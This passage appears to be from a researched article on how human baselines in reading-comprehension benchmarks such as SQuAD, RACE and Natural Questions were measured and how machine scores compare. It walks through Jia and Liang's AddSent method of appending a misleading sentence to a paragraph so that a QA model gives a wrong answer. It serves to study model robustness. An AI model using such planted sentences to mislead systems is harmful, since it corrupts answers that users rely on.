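The leaderboard figures allow a rough estimate of how many misses were real mistakes. When people missed an exact match, their average F1 was (91.221 − 82.304) / 17.696, or 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.34 for Microsoft's system and 0.35 for Alibaba's. If a boundary disagreement typically scores 0.67, as in the monsoon example, and every other miss scores zero, then people gave answers that shared no words with any reference on about 4% of the test questions, and the two systems did so on 8% to 9%. The 0.67 is a guess, but similar values lead to the same conclusion, that the systems matched people on exact match but got about twice as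 many answers plainly wrong.

The Associated Press story describes a question that Microsoft's system got wrong. The question was which member of the Carolina Panthers, an American football team, had the most interceptions in the 2015 season. The passage lists seven for Kurt Coleman and four for Josh Norman, but the system chose Norman. Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft's research division said the question needed "some very simple reasoning" that the machine could not do.

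The first entry to pass the human F1 score was also from Microsoft. Its system, nlnet, scored 91.677 on 26 September 2018, more than eight months after the announcements.

### Adding a misleading sentence

Liang had a particular reason to be cautious. Six months before the announcements, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had shown that adding one sentence to a paragraph was often enough to mislead a SQuAD system. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. Jia and Liang added a sentence about the jersey number that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A leading system that had answered correctly then changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

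They generated most of these sentences automatically, with a procedure called AddSent:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26. For this question the fake answer is "Central Park".
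3. About 50 hand-written rules join the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers correct the grammar independently, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each one at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that lowers the system's score most. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one at random. Jia and Liang ran both on 1,000 questions from the development set. For the human score, they took a majority vote of three crowd workers.

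| F1 on 1,000 questions | Original paragraph | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Best of the 16 on the original | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |

Most of the 13.1 points that people lost under AddSent come from the scoring. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five attempts, and people make occasional slips whatever the text says. Someone who slips on 3% of questions will slip at least once in five attempts 14% of the time. Jia and Liang therefore consider AddOneSent the fairer test of people. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost nearly 29.

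The wrong answers support this reading. When their answers went from right to wrong, the four main systems chose a phrase from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people.

Jia and Liang also trained a system on misleading sentences, which raised its F1 under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a new list of fake answers, the same system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the original fake answers, such as Jeff Dean.

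The attack is artificial, and some of its sentences are absurd, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." People may dismiss such a sentence because they know something about Alaska or because it obviously doesn't belong. So the experiment shows that the systems of 2017 relied heavily on word overlap with the question, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do on ordinary text not written to fool them, which is what Miller and colleagues tested.

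### Sitting the test again

Miller and colleagues doubted that SQuAD's crowd workers made a good human baseline, because the workers did not know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes and received no feedback. So the graduate students and postdocs among the authors answered questions themselves, using the workers' interface. Each first answered 500 practice questions from the training set and compared their answers with the stored ones. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the development set, since the test set is private.

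The authors scored 95.1 F1, almost four points above the human score of 91.2 on the leaderboard. Practice with the wording and greater care probably each explain part of the difference. The marking may also have contributed. SQuAD's method takes away one reference answer before marking a human's, but the authors had not written any of the reference answers, so theirs could be marked against the full set. The study doesn't separate these effects.

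With this score, SQuAD 1.1 has three human baselines, one from the 2016 paper, one from the leaderboard and one from practised readers. The date machines caught up depends on which baseline and measure are used. The dates below are those of the leaderboard entries.

| Human baseline | Human score | First system to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 paper, exact match | 77.0 | Interactive AoA Reader, 77.8 | 25 July 2017 |
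| 2016 paper, F1 | 86.8 | BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo, 87.4 | 17 November 2017 |
| Leaderboard, exact match | 82.3 | r-net+ (Microsoft), 82.7 | 3 January 2018 |
| Leaderboard, F1 | 91.2 | nlnet (Microsoft), 91.7 | 26 September 2018 |
| Practised readers, F1 | 95.1 | XLNet, 95.1 | 21 May 2019 |

These dates span 22 months, with the January 2018 announcements in the middle, and there is no obvious reason to prefer that date to the others. The comparison in the last row is slightly inexact because the practised readers answered questions from the development set, while XLNet, a language model from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, was scored on the test set. Systems generally scored about the same on both sets.

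### Four new test sets

Miller and colleagues also built four new test sets with SQuAD's own procedure. They got the original code from its makers, and used the same instructions, the same worker qualifications and the same pay, adjusted for inflation. They matched the length of the passages too. Only the source of the text changed:

| Source of the passages | Questions | Average F1 lost by systems | F1 lost by people |
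|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times articles from 2015 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts from January 2016 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set was there to check for overfitting. By 2020 researchers had been submitting systems to the same SQuAD test for almost four years, and each could see which ideas had scored well. Even with the questions hidden, this can tune a whole field to the quirks of one test set. Miller and colleagues split the change in a system's loss (its error, so lower is better) into three parts:

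change from old test to new test = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The adaptivity gap is the part of the score difference caused by tuning to the old test, the distribution gap is the part caused by a different kind of text, and the generalisation gap is the part caused by chance in which questions were sampled. When the new test also comes from Wikipedia, the distribution gap should be close to zero. With nearly 8,000 questions, chance shifts the score by only about 0.6 F1 points either way, so any large drop would point to overfitting.

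The 2020 retest showed almost no overfitting. Systems' scores on the new Wikipedia questions closely followed their scores on the old ones, and later systems, which had the most opportunity to overfit, did not lose noticeably more than early ones. Development-set scores also matched test scores, except for three systems trained on the development set.

The human score is useful here in a way it wasn't in 2018, because without it XLNet's 2.7-point drop on the new Wikipedia questions could easily be mistaken for mild overfitting. The practised readers, who can't have overfitted, also lost 2.7 points, so the new questions, or the new workers' answers to them, were a little harder to match.

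### Level on Wikipedia, ten points apart on Amazon

XLNet and people both scored 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews XLNet fell to 81.7 and people to 92.1, a gap of 10.4 points. The same kind of worker had written both sets of questions under the same instructions. On the New York Times, XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match, while other strong systems lost only about two F1 points and people almost nothing. Miller and colleagues call XLNet's result there a clear outlier and could not explain it by differences in punctuation characters.

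XLNet's tie with people showed that it answered SQuAD-style questions about Wikipedia as well as practised readers did, and this held up on new Wikipedia articles. But the tie was almost no help in predicting the trouble XLNet would have with product reviews.

The human figures are based on about 1,000 questions per test set, so each has a standard error of somewhat under one point. This is far too small to explain a 10-point gap, but it leaves the exact size of the human losses uncertain. A bigger worry is that the researchers answered the questions themselves. They presumably knew that a stable human score would be the more interesting result, and they may have tried harder than most people would. Their scores are therefore a good estimate of what careful readers can do, but not of how the average reader would perform.

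Miller and colleagues also found little evidence that systems scored lower on Amazon reviews and Reddit posts because fair questions are harder to write for those texts. They labelled 192 questions from each set by hand and found that 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon needed outside knowledge to connect the wording of the question with the text, against 8.3% on SQuAD. But when they reweighted each system's SQuAD scores by reasoning type to match the new sets, the predicted drop was almost nothing. Reweighting by answer type predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the actual average loss was 14.0. They then went through 1,839 Amazon questions by hand, and removing the faulty questions and answers changed system scores by less than 0.1 points on average.

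The human score is the strongest check on whether the questions had become ambiguous or unanswerable. If they had, people would have lost as much as the systems did. People lost 3 points, so at most a small part of the systems' 17-point loss can come from faults that affect every reader. Nobody has fully explained the rest, and Miller and colleagues say that standard measures of difficulty don't account for it.

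Their results are less discouraging about SQuAD as a measure of progress. Systems that did better on SQuAD also did better on every new test set, and their ranking changed little. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon. An early system, AllenNLP BiDAF, fell 21.0 points, from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon, while a later one, XLNET-123, fell 9.2, from 94.9 to 85.7. The pattern was similar when they ran all the systems on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, although the scores scattered more widely around the trend. A rising SQuAD score did reflect a more general improvement, but the comparison with people didn't carry over.

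Training on more kinds of data helped some systems. Miller and colleagues tested entries from a 2019 competition that had been trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, outscored every SQuAD-only system on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, but many others showed little or no gain, and all scored well below people.

### Newer models on changed texts

Language models trained on a large part of the web have since replaced XLNet and its rivals, but for a while misleading sentences still lowered their scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares results on ordinary SQuAD with results on Jia and Liang's misleading version. Scores were substantially lower on the misleading version, both for the models straight after their initial training and for the versions trained further. The comparison does not include a human score.

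Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested a gentler kind of change. They replaced SQuAD passages with other versions of the same paragraph from Wikipedia's edit history, and kept only questions whose stored answers were still in the text. Systems trained specifically for SQuAD lost at most about 3% of their F1, even on the worst-affected group of questions, and people were almost unaffected. The researchers then collected questions that those systems had got wrong after an edit, and found that the large language models they tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), struggled with them too. But a set made up of one system's failures is bound to be hard for similar systems, and it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

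Later that year the same researchers, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, found a much larger effect in smaller models (*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, 2025). They used eight models whose training data is public, so that they could measure how far an edited passage had moved from the version the model saw in training. They sorted the passages into ten bins by similarity and dropped any question that a model could answer without the passage. OLMo 2, a model with seven billion parameters, answered 71.1% of BoolQ's yes/no questions correctly when the passage was close to its training text, but only 12.5% in the bin for heavily changed passages.

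A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is far below guessing, possibly because the filter removes every question that the model gets right from memory. A model that ignores the passage and repeats its original answer will therefore score close to zero. If that is the reason, OLMo 2 was using the familiar passages and mostly ignoring the unfamiliar ones. The lowest bin may also hold few questions, which would make its score unreliable. Human accuracy showed no consistent decline across the bins on the four datasets where the researchers measured it, so the questions were still answerable from the passages. Two people answered each question, and a third settled disagreements. But the largest of the eight models has 13 billion parameters, and all of them are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

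Nobody seems to have published scores for those leading systems on the four test sets from 2020. They would probably do much better than XLNet did, and the 10-point gap on Amazon reviews may well have closed. But the old questions are no longer a reliable way to check, because Miller and colleagues put all four sets online with their answers, and newer models could easily have been trained on them. A fair retest would need new reviews, new questions about them, and people willing to practise on 500 examples first.

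## RACE: exam questions with two human scores

RACE had two human baselines from the start, 21 points apart, whereas SQuAD acquired its competing baselines over several years. Lai and colleagues reported in 2017 that crowd workers answered 73.3% of the RACE questions correctly, and that the "ceiling human performance" was 94.5%. The best systems of 2019 and 2020 scored far above the crowd workers and slightly below the ceiling.

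### From exam papers to a dataset

Lai and colleagues took RACE's English exams from three public Chinese websites, which held about 138,000 passages and 520,000 questions. They removed questions that did not have exactly four options or that relied on pictures, tables or underlining. One site stored its answers as images, so they read them with two text-recognition programs and discarded any answer on which the programs disagreed. This left 27,933 passages with 97,687 questions.

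About 29% of the questions come from middle-school exams, for pupils aged 12 to 15, and the rest come from high-school exams. The high-school passages are longer, averaging 353 words compared with 231 for middle school. The answer options can use any wording, so a question can ask for the best title or the author's attitude. Crowd workers judged that simple word matching would be enough to answer 15.8% of RACE questions, compared with 39.8% of SQuAD questions in an earlier study.

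### Where the 73.3% came from

The crowd score was a by-product of labelling questions by the kind of reasoning they needed. Lai and colleagues put 100 passages on Amazon Mechanical Turk, half from each school level, with five questions each. Two workers answered and labelled each question. Only "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for their record, could take part. They earned $0.70 for a middle-school passage and $1.00 for a high-school one. At SQuAD's rate of $9 an hour, that pays for about five and seven minutes respectively to read the passage, answer five questions and classify them.

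Workers scored 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school ones. The published overall figure is 73.3%, lower than the plain average of 77.3%. It seems to give middle school a weight of one quarter, which is close to its share of the passages.

Lai and colleagues did not trust this score because they could not be sure that every worker had worked carefully on the long, difficult high-school passages. They checked questions by hand, found 94.5% valid (95.4% for middle school and 94.2% for high school), and called this the human ceiling, although no reader had obtained that score.

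The workers' labels are a rough check on the audit. They marked 5.8% of the questions as ambiguous or impossible to answer from the passage, close to the 5.5% that Lai and colleagues rejected. The two groups agreed less well within each school level, but about one faulty question in eighteen seems a reasonable estimate. A perfect reader could still score above 94.5%, because guessing on the faulty questions would get about a quarter of them right and bring the score to nearly 96%.

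Carelessness probably explains only part of the 21-point gap between the two figures. If careful workers scored at the ceiling and careless ones guessed, scoring 25%, guesses would have to make up about 15% of the middle-school answers and 36% of the high-school ones. Some workers may well have given up on the longer passages, but it seems more likely that many read them properly and still got hard questions wrong. A careful adult's true score is therefore probably somewhere between the two figures, and nobody seems to have measured it. Lai and colleagues also give no scores for the pupils who sat the exams.

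### Eighteen points ahead or three behind

In 2017 the best system scored far below both human baselines, so the choice between them did not affect the conclusion. Six years later, Declerck and colleagues found that the crowd workers had dropped to 21st place on the RACE leaderboard, almost 20 points behind the best system. The highest score in Papers With Code 2's archive of published results, *Reading Comprehension on RACE*, is 91.4%, from a 2020 ensemble built on the language model ALBERT.

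| System | Score | Gap to crowd workers (73.3) | Gap to ceiling (94.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention Reader, 2017 | 44.1 | −29.2 | −50.4 |
| Megatron-BERT ensemble, 2019 | 90.9 | +17.6 | −3.6 |
| ALBERT ensemble, 2020 | 91.4 | +18.1 | −3.1 |

Researchers have interpreted these results in opposite ways. Dzendzik and colleagues reported both human scores in their survey and still listed RACE as unsolved in September 2021, ten months after the ALBERT result. Declerck and colleagues used the crowd score, which makes the systems look superhuman.

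The ceiling is more useful than the crowd score for judging how much the system had left to learn. The ALBERT ensemble missed 8.6% of the questions. Faulty questions can account for at most about 5.5 points of that, so at least about 3.1 points must be real mistakes. The crowd score cannot show this, but it shows that the system did better than hurried, modestly paid readers.

Today's leading systems are far stronger than ALBERT and have probably closed most of the gap. RACE could not measure much further progress. Its questions and answers have been public since 2017, so a score well above 96% would suggest that a system had memorised the answer key, including its errors.

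### CNN/Daily Mail: an audit with no human score

Some benchmarks have an audit but no human score. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind made more than a million questions from news articles that came with bullet-point summaries. A program removed one name from a bullet point, and the reader had to use the article to work out which name was missing. The program also replaced all names with numbered codes so that systems could not answer from general knowledge.

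In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) sorted 100 of the CNN questions by hand and compared the result with their neural network's answers.

| Type of question | Questions | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same words surround the answer in the article | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence paraphrases the question | 41 | 39 |
| Partial clues | 19 | 17 |
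| Needs several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Mistakes in the codes | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 1 |

They thought the last two types, which made up 25% of the sample, would make it hard to score much above 75%. In one question, for example, the program had given the same group different codes in the article and the summary. The network scored 73.6% on the full CNN test set, and they concluded that systems had almost reached the ceiling.

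The network got 70 of the 75 answerable questions right (93%), but only 4 of the 25 unanswerable ones. Its total of 74% looks mediocre mainly because 21 of its 26 errors were on the unanswerable questions.

The ceiling is less certain. With 100 questions, the 25% has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the true share could be from about 17% to 34%, which puts the ceiling between about 66% and 83%. The Gated-Attention Reader soon reached 77.9% on CNN, which is within that range but above the estimated ceiling of 75%. Chen and colleagues also looked only at CNN questions, though they drew the same conclusion for the Daily Mail half of the dataset. They judged for themselves which questions people could not answer and did not ask anyone else to try. Lai and colleagues later wrote that machines were close to human performance on CNN/Daily Mail, but Dzendzik and colleagues list no human score for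 it.

### BookTest: people answer what the machine missed

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, had people try questions from the Children's Book Test to estimate how much room for improvement remained. Facebook researchers had made the test from children's stories. The reader sees 20 consecutive sentences and must fill a gap in the next one from ten options. The Facebook researchers had reported a human score of 81.6%, whether the missing word was a name or a common noun.

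Bajgar and colleagues trained an ensemble on BookTest, a similar dataset more than 60 times larger. It scored 78.4% on names, 3.2 points below people, and 83.7% on common nouns, 2.1 points above them. Judging by the human baseline, models had little room to improve on names and none on common nouns.

They then picked 50 name questions and 50 noun questions that the ensemble had got wrong and divided them among ten colleagues, none of them a native English speaker. The ten had unlimited time and knew that a machine had failed on these questions, which the researchers hoped would motivate them. They answered 66% of the name questions and 82% of the noun questions correctly.

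From this it is possible to calculate how often at least one of the two, the ensemble or a person, would be right:

combined score = machine score + (1 − machine score) × human score on the questions the machine missed

For names this is 0.784 + 0.216 × 0.66, or about 92.7%, and for nouns 0.837 + 0.163 × 0.82, or about 97.1%. Bajgar and colleagues give these as "over 92%" and "over 96%". Systems therefore still had at least 14 points to gain on names and 13 on nouns. Neither the machine score nor the human baseline shows this, because each counts only one side's correct answers. When people and machines miss different questions, the average human score is not an upper limit on machine performance.

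Fifty questions are enough here because the 66% applies only to the 21.6% of questions that the ensemble missed. Its standard error of nearly 7 points therefore adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the combined score. That score may underestimate the ceiling, since only one person tried each question and a second might have solved some that the first missed. It doesn't mean that any single reader could score 97%, because that would require knowing when to trust the ensemble.

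The noun result also casts doubt on the original human baseline. If people score 81.6% overall and 82% on the questions the machine missed, they must also score about 82% on the questions it got right. It would be strange if the questions the machine missed were no harder for people than the rest. More likely, the 81.6% was too low, as Bajgar and colleagues suspected, though they also thought machines might be able to answer some questions that people can't. A year later, Lai and colleagues still listed 81.6% as the "ceiling performance" for this test, next to their audited figure for RACE. The two numbers measure different things, and comparing them makes RACE look cleaner than it was.

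### Whose score counts

Human baselines also depend on who is tested. Practised readers beat SQuAD's crowd workers by almost four points, and other benchmarks have used groups whose scores differ by much more.

| Benchmark | Whose score | Human score | Best system then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar-S, software terms | Expert from memory / non-experts with search | 46.8 / 50.0 | 33.6 |
| Quasar-T, trivia (F1) | Expert from memory / non-experts with search | 60.4 / 60.6 | 28.5 |
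| CliCR, medical case reports (F1) | Experts / non-experts | 53.7 / 45.1 | 33.9 |
| MedQA, medical exams | Nobody (the pass mark) | 60 | 75.3 |
| Native Chinese Reader | University students | 79.2 | 59.9 |

The systems in the table date from 2017 to 2021, and current ones are far more capable.

In *QUASAR* (2017), Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen tested one expert on each dataset, a software developer and a trivia enthusiast, and between one and three non-experts. The experts had to answer from memory, while the others could search a collection of text. The near-identical scores therefore show only that a search engine roughly made up for a lack of expertise, not that expertise makes no difference. The experts had no text to consult, so their score is hardly a reading baseline. Dhingra and colleagues warn that neither score is an upper bound, since the expert's depends on what they happened to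 know and the non-experts' on how good the search engine was.

Expertise mattered more on CliCR, where readers fill in blanks in statements about clinical cases. Dzendzik and colleagues report that experts beat non-experts by 8.6 points of F1. The best system was about 20 points behind the experts and 11 behind the non-experts.

MedQA's "human" score of 60% is the exam's pass mark, not a measured result. Candidates who pass score at least 60%, so their average must be higher. Dzendzik and colleagues marked MedQA as solved because a system had scored 75.3%, but they warn readers to bear in mind where the human figure came from. The system's score would earn a pass, but it may or may not be better than a typical doctor's.

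*Native Chinese Reader* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes its questions from Chinese-language exams for native speakers in high school, and it tested people similar to those students. Thirty second-year computer science students answered 120 of the questions, with at least three students per question. They hadn't taken a Chinese course for two years, and Xu and colleagues thought they would read about as well as typical high-school pupils. They averaged 79.2%, but all three students gave the same answer on only 60.8% of the questions, so even readers well matched to the exam often disagreed.

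The gap also varied with the type of text. On modern Chinese, students scored 74.9% and the best system 61.5%. On classical poetry, students scored 91.7% and the system 41.8%. Students may find questions about the classics easy because Chinese schools teach these texts intensively and exams tend to ask what a word or sentence means. The poetry figure probably comes from very few questions, since 11 correct answers out of 12 would give 91.7%. But a 13-point gap on modern prose and a 50-point gap on poetry suggest that the overall gap of 19 points depends partly on the mix of texts.

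### Separate votes for checking questions and scoring people

Lai and colleagues worried about careless workers and faulty questions. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) took steps against both in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* Crowd workers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, including RACE. Other workers could answer these questions only after getting at least four out of five exam questions right. About a tenth of their later tasks were hidden checks with known answers, and anyone who scored below 60% on the checks could not continue.

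Five of these workers answered each question. Sugawara and colleagues picked two of the five answers at random to check the question, and kept it if at least one matched the writer's answer. They then used the majority answer among the other three to calculate the human score. They don't explain why they split the answers, but using the same ones for both would inflate the score.

Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time, and the researchers keep only questions that both checkers answered correctly. If they then use the same two answers to measure human performance, the score is 100%, whatever the workers' real ability. Keeping questions that at least one checker answered correctly would still raise the average from 80% to 0.80/0.96, or 83.3%. Collecting new answers avoids this inflation. A randomly chosen new worker still scores 80%, and a majority vote of three new workers scores 89.6%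 because of the voting, not the filter.

Having different people check the questions and supply the human score does not remove every human advantage. Questions that two people answered correctly are usually clearer or easier for other people too, so keeping only those questions favours human readers. On all the questions that passed the check, people scored 87.4% and the eight systems averaged 74.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. On the questions that both checkers had answered correctly, people scored 93.1% and the systems averaged 78.2%, a gap of 14.9 points.

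## Natural Questions: twenty-five people answer the same question

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far collected between two and five answers per question, which is too few to show how readers divide when they disagree. For Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people answer the same questions. Many of the answers differed but were still right. A system can therefore outscore a typical annotator without reading any better, so the researchers also published a second, much higher human baseline.

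### Real searches and whole pages

The questions are Google searches of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short time. Simple filters removed most searches that were not questions, and the researchers kept the remaining searches that had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. The people who typed these searches did not know the answer, unlike SQuAD's question writers, who had it in front of them. The Wikipedia page doesn't always contain the answer.

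About 50 annotators labelled the data and took 80 seconds per question on average. They worked in three steps:

1. Decide from the question alone whether it is a good one. Bad questions ask for an opinion, rest on a false assumption or make no sense.
2. Find the long answer, which is the earliest paragraph, table or list on the page with everything needed to answer the question. If there is none, mark "no answer".
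3. Inside the long answer, mark a short answer (one or more names or phrases, or yes or no) if there is one.

In the training data, annotators rejected 14% of the questions and found no answer to another 37%. They marked only a long answer for 13%, a long answer and a short phrase for 35%, and a long answer with yes or no for 1%. For a question about the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair, the long answer is a paragraph about his looks and the short answer is "jet-black". For a question about why Queen Elizabeth signs herself "Elizabeth R", the long answer is a paragraph explaining the custom, and no short phrase answers the question.

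The 307,373 training questions have one annotator each. The 7,830 development questions and 7,842 hidden test questions have five.

### Right, debatable and wrong

Four of the researchers, who had written the annotators' instructions, judged a sample of the answers, first separately and then together. They called an answer correct if it was right beyond reasonable doubt, and debatable if one reasonable person could accept it and another could object. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the example of a search for the first person to see Earth from space. The annotator had marked a passage calling Yuri Gagarin the first human in outer space. The researchers judged this debatable, partly because his spacecraft might not have had a window.

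| Expert judgement | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

The researchers counted debatable answers as good ones, so they put the annotators' accuracy at 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. If they had counted debatable answers as wrong, the figures would have been 59% and 51%.

Another 24 people then annotated each question. The study covered 302 questions according to the paper's abstract and 139 according to the main text. The paper's counts of individual answers add up to 139, so the expert judgements cover that many questions. The larger sample may include questions for which the first annotator found no answer. About half of all questions have a long answer, so roughly 148 of the 302 would have one, which is close to 139.

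The share of the 25 people who answered a question was a good guide to the quality of the answer. When more than 80% answered, the experts nearly always accepted the answer, and when fewer than 20% did, they usually rejected it. Most debatable answers fell in between. Where at least 40% of people had answered, the experts accepted 114 of 122 answers. Below 40% there were only 17 answers, and the experts seem to have rejected six. The paper gives the rejected share as "11/17" and "over 35%", but 11 of 17 is 65%, and only six rejections would fit the overall figure of 10% wrong. If six is right, the experts accepted 11 of the 17 answers that most annotators had failed to find.

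The researchers' most extreme case is the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". They report 11 distinct short answers, all of them correct. Six people marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six chose longer phrases that named the valve and the arteries, and five thought that no short answer was suitable. These responses include at most nine different short answers, so the researchers may have counted the parts of some answers separately.

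Answers to most questions vary less than this. The most popular long answer to a question accounts for 83% of the long answers people gave, and the top two account for 96%. For short answers, the most popular one accounts for 64% and the top three for 90%.

### Two out of five

Each development and test question is scored against the responses of five annotators. If at least two of them gave an answer, a system scores only if its answer is identical to one of theirs. Otherwise, it scores only by responding "no answer". The rule is the same for long and short answers, and there is no partial credit for overlapping words.

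The F1 score here counts questions, not shared words:

precision = correct answers / answers given

recall = correct answers / questions that need an answer

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as token F1. A system that answers only when its confidence is high will have high precision and low recall.

Requiring two annotators limits the effect of one annotator's mistake, but it also denies credit to a reader who finds a good answer that the others overlooked.

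### Outscoring one annotator

Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that a system trained on single annotators' answers can score higher than a single annotator. Their argument is easiest to follow when the page has only one candidate answer. Suppose each annotator marks it with probability g, independently of the others, and otherwise marks "no answer". The key then calls for "no answer" when none or only one of the five marks it:

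chance that "no answer" is correct = (1 − g)^5 + 5g(1 − g)^4

For g = 0.4, this is 0.078 + 0.259 = 0.337, so giving the answer is correct 66.3% of the time. An annotator picked at random answers 40% of the time and declines 60% of the time, and so scores

0.4 × 0.663 + 0.6 × 0.337 = 0.467

or 46.7%. A system that always answers this sort of question scores 66.3%, almost 20 points more. It doesn't need to know whether the answer is a good one. It needs only to know how often annotators mark answers like this, and then to give the response that is more likely to score every time.

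Answering and marking "no answer" are equally likely to be right when g, the chance that an annotator answers, is about 0.314. The best policy is therefore to answer whenever g is above that threshold, even when most annotators would mark "no answer".

| Chance that an annotator answers | Best response | Score of the best policy | Score of a random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No answer | 91.9% | 83.5% |
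| 30% | No answer | 52.8% | 51.1% |
| 40% | Answer | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| 60% | Answer | 91.3% | 58.3% |
| 80% | Answer | 99.3% | 79.6% |

The causes of this lead vary. At 80%, the few annotators who find nothing have probably missed something, so a system that answers avoids a real mistake. At 40% or 60%, reasonable people may differ about whether the passage answers the question, and the system gains only by being consistent. A system gets the same advantage on SQuAD by always marking the most popular answer boundary.

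The system gains more when a question has several good answers. Suppose annotators answer the question about blood in the same proportions as the 25 did, and the six longer phrases are all different. A system that always gives the most popular answer, "to the lungs", will match the key about 74% of the time, and a random annotator about 41%. Someone who marks "lungs" has a 58% chance of matching the key, and someone who names the arteries about 18%, although the experts accepted all of these answers.

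The highest-scoring response can even be one that the experts rejected. For the question "what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz", Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that nine of the 25 people marked a long answer, and six of those nine chose the same plot summary, which the experts judged wrong. If five new annotators chose answers at the same rates, "no answer" would be scored correct 41% of the time and the plot summary 55%.

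These calculations assume that the annotators are interchangeable and that the system has learned their habits perfectly. No real system learns them perfectly, but 307,373 training answers from the same kind of annotator give a system a lot to learn from.

### The super-annotator

Since a system could beat one annotator this way, the researchers also estimated the highest score a system could be expected to reach. For each question, they used five of the 25 responses as the key and combined the other 20 into an imaginary "super-annotator". The super-annotator gives the most common answer if at least eight of the 20 people answered, and "no answer" otherwise. The researchers don't explain why they chose eight. If they chose it because it scored best on these questions, the estimate is slightly too high.

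| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, single annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, super-annotator | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Pooling annotators improves recall most, because one annotator with 80 seconds for a whole Wikipedia page often overlooks a passage that many people would find, and a pool rarely does.

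The expert judgements give a rough idea of how much of the single annotator's shortfall in precision was bad reading. The marking rule gave no credit to 19.6% of a single annotator's long answers, but the experts judged only 10% of annotators' long answers wrong. For short answers the figures are 36.6% and 16%. So the experts accepted about half of the answers that the marking rule rejected. There is no similar check for recall, because the experts did not search the pages for answers that annotators had missed.

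Even the super-annotator scores well below 100, because the answer key depends on which five people wrote it. When g is 0.4, even the best reader can't expect to score more than 66.3%. The researchers therefore treat the super-annotator's scores as an effective upper bound for systems.

It is debatable whether a pool of 20 people is a fair human baseline. A single reader doesn't consult 19 others, and at 80 seconds each the pool spends almost 27 minutes on a question. The pool also uses information that no single reader has, since it knows how the others voted, and those votes partly reflect the annotators rather than the text. However, a trained system has similar information, and the strongest entries on the leaderboard usually combine several models, much as the pool combines several people.

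The pool is therefore the better standard for judging how much a system could still gain on this test, while the single annotator is better for judging whether the system did as well as one person in a hurry. Neither shows how well a careful person would do with plenty of time. Nobody seems to have tested practised readers on Natural Questions, as Miller and colleagues did on SQuAD.

The pool size of 20 is also arbitrary, since it is the number left from the 25 people after five supplied the answer key. A pool of five, like SQuAD 2.0's, would presumably score between 73.4 and 87.2 on long answers, so whether a system scoring 80 is above or below human performance could depend on the size of the pool.

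### Three ideas of human performance in TyDi QA

*TyDi QA* uses almost the same task in 11 languages, including Finnish, Telugu and Swahili. Its question writers saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something they wanted to know that the text didn't answer. "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Systems choose a passage and then a "minimal answer", the shortest stretch of text that answers the question. They get partial credit for a minimal answer that overlaps with the correct one. Development and test questions have three annotators each, and a system is expected to answer only if at least two of them did.

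The makers of the benchmark describe three ways to think about human performance:

- In a fair contest, the score is the chance that a correct answer counts as correct, as in a trivia competition. The organisers would need a list of every correct answer.
- In a game with preferred answers, players score by giving the answer that most people would choose. A large pool of people does this well, and so does a well-trained system. The super-annotator belongs here.
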